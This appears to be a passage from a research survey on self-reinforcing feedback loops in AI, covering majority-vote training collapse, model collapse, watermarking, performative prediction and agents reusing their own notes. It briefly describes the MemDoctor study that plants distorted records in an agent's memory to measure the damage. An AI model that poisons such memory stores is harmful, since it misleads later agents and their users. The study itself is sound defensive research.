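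Average accuracy can hide what happens to these problems during training. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems as they trained three small models with TTRL. The models kept solving 44.5% of the problems, got worse on 21.6%, and newly learned only 0.7%. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500, yet its average accuracy held steady or rose slightly because training made it more consistent on problems it could already solve. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the same set because it already answered most of the problems correctly before training.

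On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training. By the last third of training it won almost none, and it rarely came back. Lin and colleagues found that how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next can serve as a warning sign, without needing true labels. This rate falls as the model settles on an answer, before accuracy visibly drops. They used it to reduce the reward on doubtful problems and to give a small reward to strong minority answers, which raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5%. The method delays the model from settling on one answer, but the rate of change doesn't show which of the competing answers is right.

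### Why wrong labels can still help

TTRL can improve the majority answer itself, so it must do more than reinforce each problem's first majority. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample majority on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all had a wrong majority answer. The model became fully confident in the wrong answers, but its scores on two other mathematics benchmarks still improved.

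Wilson and colleagues attribute this to how training updates a model's parameters. For each problem, the training algorithm computes a *gradient*, the direction to adjust the parameters to earn more reward on that problem. It then adds up the gradients for a batch of problems and makes a single adjustment. All problems share the same parameters, so the model's output on each problem changes mostly because of the other problems in the batch. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output in the Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% in Llama-3.2-3B. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output for that problem. In the first batch, the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the problems whose majority answer was wrong.

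What matters is whether the wrong labels push in a common direction. Suppose each reward is reversed at random with probability ε. A correct reward contributes A to the update and a reversed one contributes −A, so the expected contribution is:

(1 − ε)A + ε(−A) = (1 − 2ε)A

If 30% of the rewards are reversed at random, the expected step points the same way but is 40% as long. The reversals also add noise, but over a batch of B problems the noise grows only with the square root of B, while the useful signal grows with B. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch doesn't remove them.

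Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the true rewards, either at random or by a common rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. They then scored how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of an update from true labels. A score of 1 means the two point the same way, and a negative score means they point in opposing directions. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

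| Rewards reversed | Direction after random reversals | Direction after reversals by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting, which gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these answers, scored 0.997. Its errors behaved like the random ones because the majority's mistakes tended to differ from problem to problem. A reward model scored slightly but measurably lower, at 0.982, because it gives higher scores to the same kinds of answer on every problem. The errors that persuasion causes in human ratings also follow a common pattern.

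The benefit also carried over to problems outside the training set. After 20 updates with majority voting, Qwen3-4B-Base had a correct majority on 13 of the 66 hard problems it had previously got wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, and it lost few of the problems it had previously got right. Training with true labels helped more. On all of MATH-500, majority voting raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from true labels, but it raised the accuracy of the 64-sample majority by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from true labels. Most of the gain from voting therefore came from the model more consistently giving the answer that was already its most common one.

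This fits with the votes adding no evidence about any one problem. A model's majority answers are right more often than its single answers, so the votes contain information, but that information was already in the model's probabilities. Training can make the model use it more consistently, but further rounds of training count the same information again.

### Why training later collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, using either the majority vote among the model's own answers or true labels as the training signal. At first the two worked equally well. Then the model trained on majority votes became more consistent in its answers but less accurate. Changing the training settings delayed this decline but almost never prevented it, and the most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*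 (2026) also reports that, over prolonged training, majority voting remained stable only when a model specialised in mathematics was trained on mathematics.

The model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. The theory that the model settles on its first majority answer to a single problem can't explain this difference.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models collapse as an effect of problems on one another. In a simple example, there are many yes-or-no problems, half leaning towards yes and half towards no. Each problem has its own parameters, and all share one that shifts every answer in the same direction, towards yes or no. With three samples per problem, the average push on a problem is proportional to F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of yes.

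If half the problems have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4, the pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, and their effects on the shared parameter cancel. If chance then shifts the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025, and the remainder moves the shared parameter further towards yes. The shift keeps growing while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Once the model is more confident in either answer, the net push tends to reverse a small shift.

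Collapse thus depends on a race. Each problem's own parameters receive only a small part of the training signal when there are many problems, so the model takes longer to make up its mind about each one. The shared parameter collects the signal from all of them and grows at the same speed however many there are. Ding derives the number of problems at which the shared parameter wins:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F_max / F_start])

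δ is the size of the initial chance shift, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, F_start is the initial push on a typical problem, and F_max is the largest possible push. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. Above the critical number, the model gives every problem the same answer and receives the full reward for doing so.

Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence that the direction caused collapse in that network. The theory was much less useful for forecasting. Predictions from the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk but were right no more often than always predicting collapse. Large language models also have many possible shared directions. When Ding rewarded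 the Transformer for a balanced mix of answers, it stopped giving one answer to everything but collapsed in another way unrelated to the task.

Ding's account and that of Wilson and colleagues count problems differently, which may explain why more problems help in one and hurt in the other. Wilson and colleagues varied how many problems contribute to one update, while Ding's threshold concerns the total number the model trains on. The time span also differs. Wilson and colleagues followed training for 20 updates, and the errors from separate updates were already adding up slightly faster than random ones would. They expect trouble when the same problems return repeatedly, as happens in the experiments by Lin and colleagues.

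A developer might try to prevent collapse by encouraging *exploration*, which means rewarding the model for continuing to produce several different answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how much exploration is enough in a simplified case. Suppose there are ten possible answers, the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls all ten towards equal probability with strength c. Training ends with one dominant answer if c is below 0.10 and with all ten equally likely if c is above 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leading answer already is, so preventing collapse takes the least force early in training.

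They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so a wrong answer that starts ahead of the right one stays ahead. Such exploration can only keep the right answer from disappearing. In their experiment on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, but it lowered the accuracy of a single attempt. Benefiting from the extra attempts then requires a separate way to pick out the correct one.

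### Outside checks and purchased labels

Some methods check a model's answers against a second source derived from the same model. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the label for a question either from the model's answers to a rephrased version or from a "teacher" that is a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions. Both make training more stable. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 93.7% with rephrased questions and 89.8% with ordinary majority voting. Rephrasing exposes answers that depend on the wording, but a model that misunderstands a concept is likely to misunderstand it in both versions, and the teacher inherits the model's misconceptions.

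*TRUER* (2026) objects to several methods of training on self-generated answers because a check that shares the model's reasoning errors may not provide enough evidence to reject a wrong majority answer. It proposes a separately trained corrector that stays fixed while the model learns, so the model's training can't change the corrector's standards. The corrector may still have blind spots of its own.

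Liao and colleagues add evidence from running code. A language model turns the calculations in each attempt into Python code, an interpreter runs the code, and the language model compares the result with the attempt's answer. An attempt that passes this check counts as several votes instead of one. For example, suppose 40 of 64 attempts give a wrong answer and 24 give the right one. If 3 of the wrong attempts and 10 of the right ones pass, and each pass counts as five votes, the wrong answer gets 37 + 15 = 52 votes and the right one gets 14 + 50 = 64.

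The extra votes raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, from 15.8% under ordinary voting to 20.8%. On the easier MATH-500, the score rose from 73.0% to 74.6%. The difference was clearest on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, where a logic program can check an answer. Ordinary majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with the checks raised it to 78.5%.

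The checks were right only 73.2% of the time in the AIME experiment, because the language model sometimes translated an attempt badly. Giving extra votes to attempts that passed was more reliable than accepting only those attempts. Code can also confirm the arithmetic in a solution that sets up the problem wrongly. Such errors are less likely in formal-language proofs and in programs with a full set of tests. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that such checks scale better than voting because a compiler or proof checker does not get worse as the model changes.

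Where no program can check an answer, the developer can pay for some true labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, examined which ones to buy. Their method trains two small classifiers alongside the model. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the method keeps the most reliable cases as they are. For the remaining problems, the second estimates how much a true label would change the rewards. The developer buys labels where the expected change is largest and drops the rest.

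| Labels used for Qwen3-8B-Base | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels chosen at random, majority vote for the rest | 35.5% |
| 20% true labels chosen by the classifiers, doubtful cases dropped | 43.6% |
| All true labels | 44.6% |

A fifth of the true labels therefore gave most of the benefit of having them all, but only when the method chose them well and discarded other doubtful cases. Choosing the same number at random did not help, because the remaining wrong majority answers still made training collapse. With the 4-billion-parameter version of the model, the selected labels reached 37.1%, closing only a little over half of the gap between majority voting (32.0%) and true labels (41.1%).

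Wang, Lu and colleagues also found that leaving out problems whose majority answer was wrong was enough to stabilise training. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that wrong labels cancel out. The length of training probably explains much of the difference, because their models went through the training set twice and small shared errors had more time to build up. A developer planning a short run on varied problems has less reason to buy labels than one planning a long run.

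### Text that returns as training data

In the second loop, nobody asks the model to judge anything. It writes text, the text enters a training set, and the next model learns to imitate it. A simple statistical example shows what can go wrong. Take a normal distribution with variance σ², draw n values from it, and fit a new normal distribution to those values. Then draw n values from the new distribution, fit again, and repeat. The standard fit slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean. On average each generation keeps 1 − 1/n of the variance, so after t generations the expected variance is:

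σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

| Values drawn per generation | Variance left after 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% |

Even after correcting for the underestimate, the variance still shrinks towards zero in a typical run. The average variance over many runs stays constant, but only because a few runs end up with enormous variances. The fitted mean also drifts, and under the standard fit its total movement eventually has a variance of σ², the same as that of a single value from the original distribution. The fitted distribution therefore narrows to a value that is about as informative as one original observation.

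In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original data in each generation's training set made the decline much smaller.

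Their main experiments threw away most or all of the original text, which few developers would do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that data normally accumulates. They analysed a linear regression that repeatedly trains on its own predictions. When each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first fit. When new data joins the old, the noise from round i has a weight of only 1/i², and the total is:

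1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first fit, however many rounds follow. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in experiments with small language models and image generators. The original data prevents collapse because it is the only part of the mixture that the model did not produce. The generated text still adds no information about the world beyond what the original data contained.

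In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, so a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have seen almost nothing wrong. But its confidence, which the researchers had first adjusted to match its accuracy, ended 4.9 percentage points too high, and accuracy among the fifth of answers it was most confident about fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

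Self-training does not have to have this effect. If a model p learns from exact samples of its own distribution, the expected gradient is zero:

E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1, so their sum cannot change. The average update from training on the model's own text is therefore zero, as it should be if the text contains no new information. Sumit and colleagues traced the growing confidence to two common shortcuts. Their standard loop trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer and away from the range of answers it might have given. It also left out the least likely words when generating text, as many systems do to avoid odd output. When they trained on each answer once and sampled from the full distribution, the spread of the model's predictions on its own answers stayed flat for five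 rounds, though they ran this version only once. The normal distribution in the earlier example shrinks because each generation fits its few samples completely, which is an extreme form of training on the same answers repeatedly.

Selecting the best generated text can help, but the result depends on what selects it. Fu and colleagues proved in 2025 that keeping only text the model is confident about prevents collapse in the setting they analysed. Qiao and colleagues reported in 2026 that selection can speed up collapse when the selected data is biased. In a single run by Sumit and colleagues, training on the half of the answers the model was most confident about increased its overconfidence. An external checker adds information the model lacks, but Yi and colleagues found in 2025 that the early gains level off or reverse unless the checker is perfectly reliable.

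### Recognising a model's own text

A developer can try to keep generated text out of the training set instead of limiting the harm it does there. Designers of translation systems faced this problem well before chatbots. Their systems learned from web pages that existed in two languages, and a growing share of those pages were machine translations. A company that collected them risked training its system on the system's own mistakes.

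Venugopal and colleagues proposed a solution in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011). A translation system usually has several candidate translations of nearly equal quality. The system applies a *hash function*, a fixed rule that turns text into an apparently random string of zeros and ones, to each candidate. It then publishes a good candidate whose string has an unusually large number of ones, which readers don't notice. When the company later collects web pages, it applies the same function to them and leaves out those whose strings have too many ones.

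The method works better on large collections of text than on single sentences because the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose ordinary text yields 50% ones and watermarked text 55%. In 1,000 digits, ordinary text would average 500 ones, with a standard deviation of about 16. Watermarked text would average 550, which ordinary text would reach less than once in a thousand times. In 100 digits, watermarked text would average 55 ones, and ordinary text would have at least that many nearly a fifth of the time. A stronger preference for ones would make detection easier, but the system would have to choose worse translations more often.

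Kirchenbauer and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model generates each word, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the model slightly favours words from one of them. Anyone who knows the rule can count how many of a text's words are from the favoured lists.

For training, removing watermarked text has much the same effect as treating the model's own words as interventions. But each developer can recognise only the watermarks whose rule it knows, so it will miss text from other companies' models and from open models whose users have switched the watermark off. Most of a watermark survives small edits, but thorough paraphrasing or translation can remove it. Training only on text from before a model's release would certainly exclude that model's output, but the newly trained model would have no information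 about later events.

Such a filter can also remove useful text. If a programmer tests and corrects a model's code before publishing it, the page contains information from the tests as well as the model's output, and excluding the page discards both.

The opposite mistake is harder to prevent, because a watermark identifies wording, not the source of a claim. Suppose a student reads a model's guess that Maxwell wrote a certain paper and repeats it in an essay, in their own words. The essay carries no watermark, so it passes the filter, and the next model may count it as independent evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper.

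## Predictors and agents that observe a world they have changed

An AI system's output can also change the world that the system later observes. When a navigation app forecasts a jam on one road, drivers avoid that road and its sensors record light traffic. The reading is accurate and not copied from the app, so a filter for machine-written text would leave it in the next training set. The reading would then count as evidence against the forecast, as a prevented hospital readmission does, even though the road might have jammed without the warning.

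Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a data point Z. In the notation of interventions, D(θ) is the distribution under do(θ). The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data the model brings about:

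PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice, because a change to the model changes both its predictions and the data that score them. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces itself:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

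Retraining a stable model on new data returns the same model.

### Retraining until the error disappears

Suppose a collectors' guide predicts the price of a stamp. The stamp would sell for £10 if nobody consulted the guide, but buyers and sellers do consult it, and the stamp sells for £10 plus half the guide's prediction. The first edition predicts £10, and each later edition uses the latest sale price as its prediction.

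| Prediction | Price that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |
| … | … | … |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

The error halves with each edition, which looks like learning. At £20 the guide's prediction matches the sale price exactly, although half of that price is the guide's own effect. The match is not evidence that the stamp would have sold for £20 without the guide, because current sales would look the same if the guide had never affected the price. Data from the early editions could help to separate the two explanations, since they paired different predictions with different prices, but a developer who retrains only on recent data discards that data.

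More generally, if the outcome is a + bp for a prediction p, each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the prediction and the stable point by b. Predictions settle at a/(1 − b) when b is between −1 and 1. With a = 10 and b = −0.5, a self-defeating forecast, they go from 10 to 5, 7.5 and 6.25, approaching 6.67. With the same a and b = 1.2, they go from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and never settle.

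Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, and β is the maximum rate at which the loss's slope can change. For the stamp guide with squared error, ε is 0.5, and γ and β are both 2, so the limit is 1.

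Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions isn't met. In one counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, like a navigation app that forecasts a jam, records an empty road, forecasts an empty road and records a jam. Large neural networks generally don't meet the condition on γ, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that even when all the conditions hold, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, and in practice one stops once the updates are small enough. Small updates show that the model agrees with the data it produces, as the stamp guide also did.

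### Lower error through more influence

The most accurate model is not always the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the model predicts 50%, and rises by 2 points for every 10 points added to the prediction. A stable model predicts 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. A model that predicts 83% makes the coin land heads 77% of the time. It overstates the chance, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A developer who searches for the lowest error after deployment can therefore reward a model for steering outcomes.

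Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the influence is weak and the loss is well behaved. But neither concept includes the 70%. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework leaves out the case where nobody deploys a model, so it can't define the effect of deploying one. That effect is often what a developer most needs to know, as with medical risk scores that trigger treatment.

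### Patrols that find crime where they go

A prediction can distort the data without changing the world if people use it to choose where to look. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that directs police using past crime records. The software then learns from the crimes those officers discover and record.

Their model is an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the police draw a ball, send an officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

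When the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives in the long run is random. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so one of two identical areas could end up with 90% of patrols. When the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share tends to 100% with probability one, although B would get only about 52% if patrols were allocated in proportion to crime.

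The patrol split approaches that limit very slowly when the rates are so close. If both areas start with the same number of balls, A should still receive about 22% of patrols by the time B's count has grown a millionfold. But the split moves in the wrong direction from the start, because the urn counts discoveries but not visits. Ten crimes in 100 visits and one crime in ten visits imply the same crime rate, yet the first adds ten balls and the second adds one. Each discovery is genuine evidence about the area the officer visited, but the number of visits carries no information about crime because the system chose it.

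Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding discoveries in proportion to how often the police go to an area. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and ten go to B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime. The police will record about nine crimes in A and one in B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves an average of 0.9 for each, which reflects the equal chance of discovery per patrol. Weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol probability also corrects the imbalance, and survey statisticians do this when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

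Simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California, tested the correction. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, estimated drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn model moved towards sending every patrol to that area, while the corrected one settled around the right share. Filtering the records also worked on PredPol, a commercial program, without any change to the program. Its predictions varied wildly between simulated years without the filtering, but fluctuated around the right ratio with it.

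Crimes that residents report can limit the feedback loop, because the reports don't depend on where police patrol. If reports and discoveries have equal weight in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the formula Ensign and colleagues derive gives A 46.4% of patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate whatever the police do. In the PredPol simulations, the feedback remained a problem even with many reported incidents.

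The correction has a similar weakness because it assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate in both areas. If officers stop and search more people per visit in A, each visit there will produce more records, and adjusting for the number of visits won't remove the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime data are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution might fail as a result. The correction also requires officers to keep patrolling both areas, since weighting can't recover records from an area they don't visit.

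### Actions with nothing to compare them to

An agent that always acts the same way never collects the data that could prove it wrong. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as their theory predicts. The paper calls this a *steady state*. The agent takes the best action according to its beliefs, and those beliefs can explain everything the action leads to, so the agent has no reason to revise them. A software agent that restarts a server every night to prevent crashes would be in the same position if the server would have kept running without the restarts.

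An agent's mistaken beliefs can also affect which cases it sees. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2022) describes a firm that thinks a worker's productivity depends only on education. Suppose this is roughly true of majority workers, but education makes no difference among minority workers. The more majority workers the firm hires, the stronger the link between education and productivity in its records, which gives it a reason to hire even more from whichever group is better educated. The records are accurate, but the relationship they show depends on whom the firm has chosen to hire.

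### One log entry becomes three documents

Language-model agents both read and write files, test results and web pages. Suppose an agent is investigating a slow website and finds a log entry that suggests the database is at fault. The entry is four times as likely if the database is the cause as if it isn't, so it should raise a 50% probability to 80%. The agent writes "the database is slowing the site" in its notes. A second agent copies this into a status report, and a third uses the report to write a page for the company's internal help site. A week later, an agent searches for the cause and finds all three documents.

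If that agent gives each document a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. The correct figure is still 80%, because all three documents are based on the same log entry. If the first agent had guessed, the correct figure would be 50%.

The documents lack *provenance*, a record of where each claim came from. Within a conversation, a model can in principle treat its own earlier words as interventions, because they appear in its own turns, but a file it opens later looks the same whether or not the model wrote it.

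Newspapers have long required two independent sources for a story. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies a similar test to the pages that a search agent cites. Two reporters who each interview witnesses to the same event count as independent sources, while a press release and ten articles that paraphrase it count as one source.

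An agent can't reliably apply this test by reading the reports alone. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that identical sets of reports can come from one observation or from several, and that these two cases should lead to different beliefs. Bara tested the effect of repetition with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that extracted information from artificial documents. When a simple method combined the agent's reports as though they were independent, the method's ranges contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from the same source. Spreading a fixed number of reports over more sources closed the gap between this method and better ones.

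Removing reports that look alike is a poor substitute for knowing where each report came from. Bara tried a method that groups similar reports and counts the groups. Changing how the reports presented their content moved the average count by 1.4 groups, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources moved it by 0.04. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that software that measures similarity of meaning rated independent news reports of an event almost as close to an original article as rewrites of that article.

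Models may also ignore provenance when they have it. In the relay experiments by Huang and colleagues, models trained only to give correct probabilities on a sample of cases barely distinguished labelled repeats from new observations with the same author and reported result. In other experiments, models trusted provenance too much. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing in the conversation authenticates the claim. Provenance is therefore more useful when the software that stores a note adds it than when an agent writes it into the text.

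### How much a second report from one source adds

Counting each source once is right for exact copies, but two reports from one source can each add information. Three agents that read the same blurred photograph will make partly different mistakes, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one reading. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much stronger for reports that are each right 65% of the time. The last column of the table applies the paper's weights to a question that starts at even odds.

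| Correlation between the reports' errors | Independent reports that three agreeing ones are worth | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Four models then received problems with six reports from two sources, and were told how closely the reports depended on each other. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. An instruction to count only the first report from each source made their answers worse, typically by about 21 percentage points, because both models followed it faithfully. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies.

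Agents built on the same model are seldom at either end of the table. In Bara's experiment, errors in repeated readings of one document had a correlation of about 0.72. An agent that knows two reports have the same origin therefore still has to estimate how strongly their errors are correlated.

### Errors that agents store and reuse

Several experiments have measured the effects of errors in an agent's memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the stored records of an agent that answers questions about long conversations with images. Distorting a record raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of those wrong answers quoted the distorted record. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distortions were still in memory.

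The damage depended heavily on what other evidence the agent could consult. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 points when there was none, but by only 10 points when other records or the original images still supported the right answer. Keeping the raw observations alongside an agent's summary of them therefore seems to give considerable protection, at least against single errors planted by someone else.

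An agent's errors can spread from one task to the next. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this in an agent that plans routes for a self-driving car and uses its past plans as examples. A flawed plan influences a new one, which the agent also stores, so both can serve as examples the next time.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, examined a less direct form of this error. Many agents store general rules inferred from earlier attempts. A bad rule leads to bad actions, the agent records those actions, and it may later infer the same rule from the record. Deleting the original rule doesn't prevent this, because the actions it caused remain in memory. The second rule looks like an independent discovery, but it is based on behaviour that the first rule produced.

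Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. One kind stored its rules, while the other wrote rules for one task and then discarded them. Both kept records of what they had done and whether it had worked.

| Model and type of task | Success with stored rules | Success with discarded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
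| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding rules helped in all four cases, but this doesn't prove that flawed rules were producing more flawed rules. A rule that was right for one task may not suit the next. Wang and colleagues linked flawed old rules to flawed new ones, but they describe these links as associations, and they labelled rules as flawed according to how well later tasks went. Memory was also useful overall. Across three types of task and three models, agents that stored only rules succeeded 49.0% of the time and those that stored only records 53.5%, compared with 40.6% for a standard agent that kept nothing between tasks.

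### Searching pages that the model wrote

A model's text can also return to it through web search. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this with questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" For each question, they took web pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited in answer to it and had a model answer the question ten times from those pages. The model then turned one of its answers into an article. The article replaced one of the original pages, and the model answered the question ten more times.

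Druck and Smith count a question that asks for a list as collapsed when all ten answers name exactly the same things. With GPT-5.2 Chat, 3% of these questions had collapsed at the start, 23% after a single article and 88% after 20 rounds. In a more realistic version, where the new articles competed with the original pages in a searchable collection, 77% of the list questions still collapsed. Collapse didn't occur when no generated articles were added. The models also cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the pages would predict, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality.

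When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times from the same starting pages, different streamers remained in the answers each time. In a simulation about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* went from appearing in every answer to appearing in none. The final agreement therefore depended largely on which answers happened to become articles early, though someone who saw ten identical answers, each with citations, might mistake them for a consensus.

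These simulations measured variety, not truth, because Druck and Smith left out factual questions. They also added no new human writing to the collection, although people keep adding it to the real web. How often search tools return a model's own text is unknown, but they often return text written by some model. A detector classified 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in January 2026 as at least partly AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) warn that such pages can come to dominate search results and reduce the variety of sources.

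There is little direct evidence about agents in ordinary use. Bara's documents were artificial, the errors in *MemDoctor* were planted, and Wang and colleagues measured task success, which can fall for many reasons. These experiments show that stored errors persist and that repetition misleads simple ways of combining reports. None of them recorded a working agent's confidence in a claim before and after it came across its own note, so they don't show how often reading its own words makes an agent more confident.

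### Whether the action worked and whether the belief was right

An agent can't ignore the effects of its own actions. If it thinks the database is slowing the website and adds an index to speed up searches, it has to check that the index exists, because commands can fail and later steps may depend on this one. Finding the index is good evidence that the command worked, but no evidence that the database was the problem, because the index would be there either way.

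The site's loading time does bear on the belief. Suppose the site gets faster 80% of the time if the database was the cause, and 20% of the time if it wasn't, perhaps because fewer people are visiting. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so the improvement is as strong evidence as the log entry was. In both checks the agent observes something it changed, but only the loading time could be expected to come out differently if the agent had been wrong about the cause.

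Software tests can provide independent evidence that code is correct, but they don't always. Suppose an agent misreads a specification, writes code to match its misreading, and then writes tests based on the same misreading. The tests pass because the code does what the agent intended. They would also have passed if the agent had read the specification correctly, so the result doesn't show whether it did. The code would probably fail a test that someone else wrote from the specification.

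An agent can easily lose this difference when it writes its notes. Wang and colleagues point out that a record of what an agent did shows what happened, but not whether the agent's actions or explanations were correct. If the note says "Added an index, and loading time fell from four seconds to one", a later reader can judge how well the evidence supports the diagnosis. But an agent that later finds "Fixed the database problem" can't tell whether that conclusion was based on the loading time or only on the existence of the index.

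## Separating cause from confirmation with causal assumptions and added noise

Once the stamp guide from the earlier example settles at £20, sales can't show how much of that price the guide caused, because the guide, like most deployed predictors, always makes the same prediction when it has the same information about a stamp.

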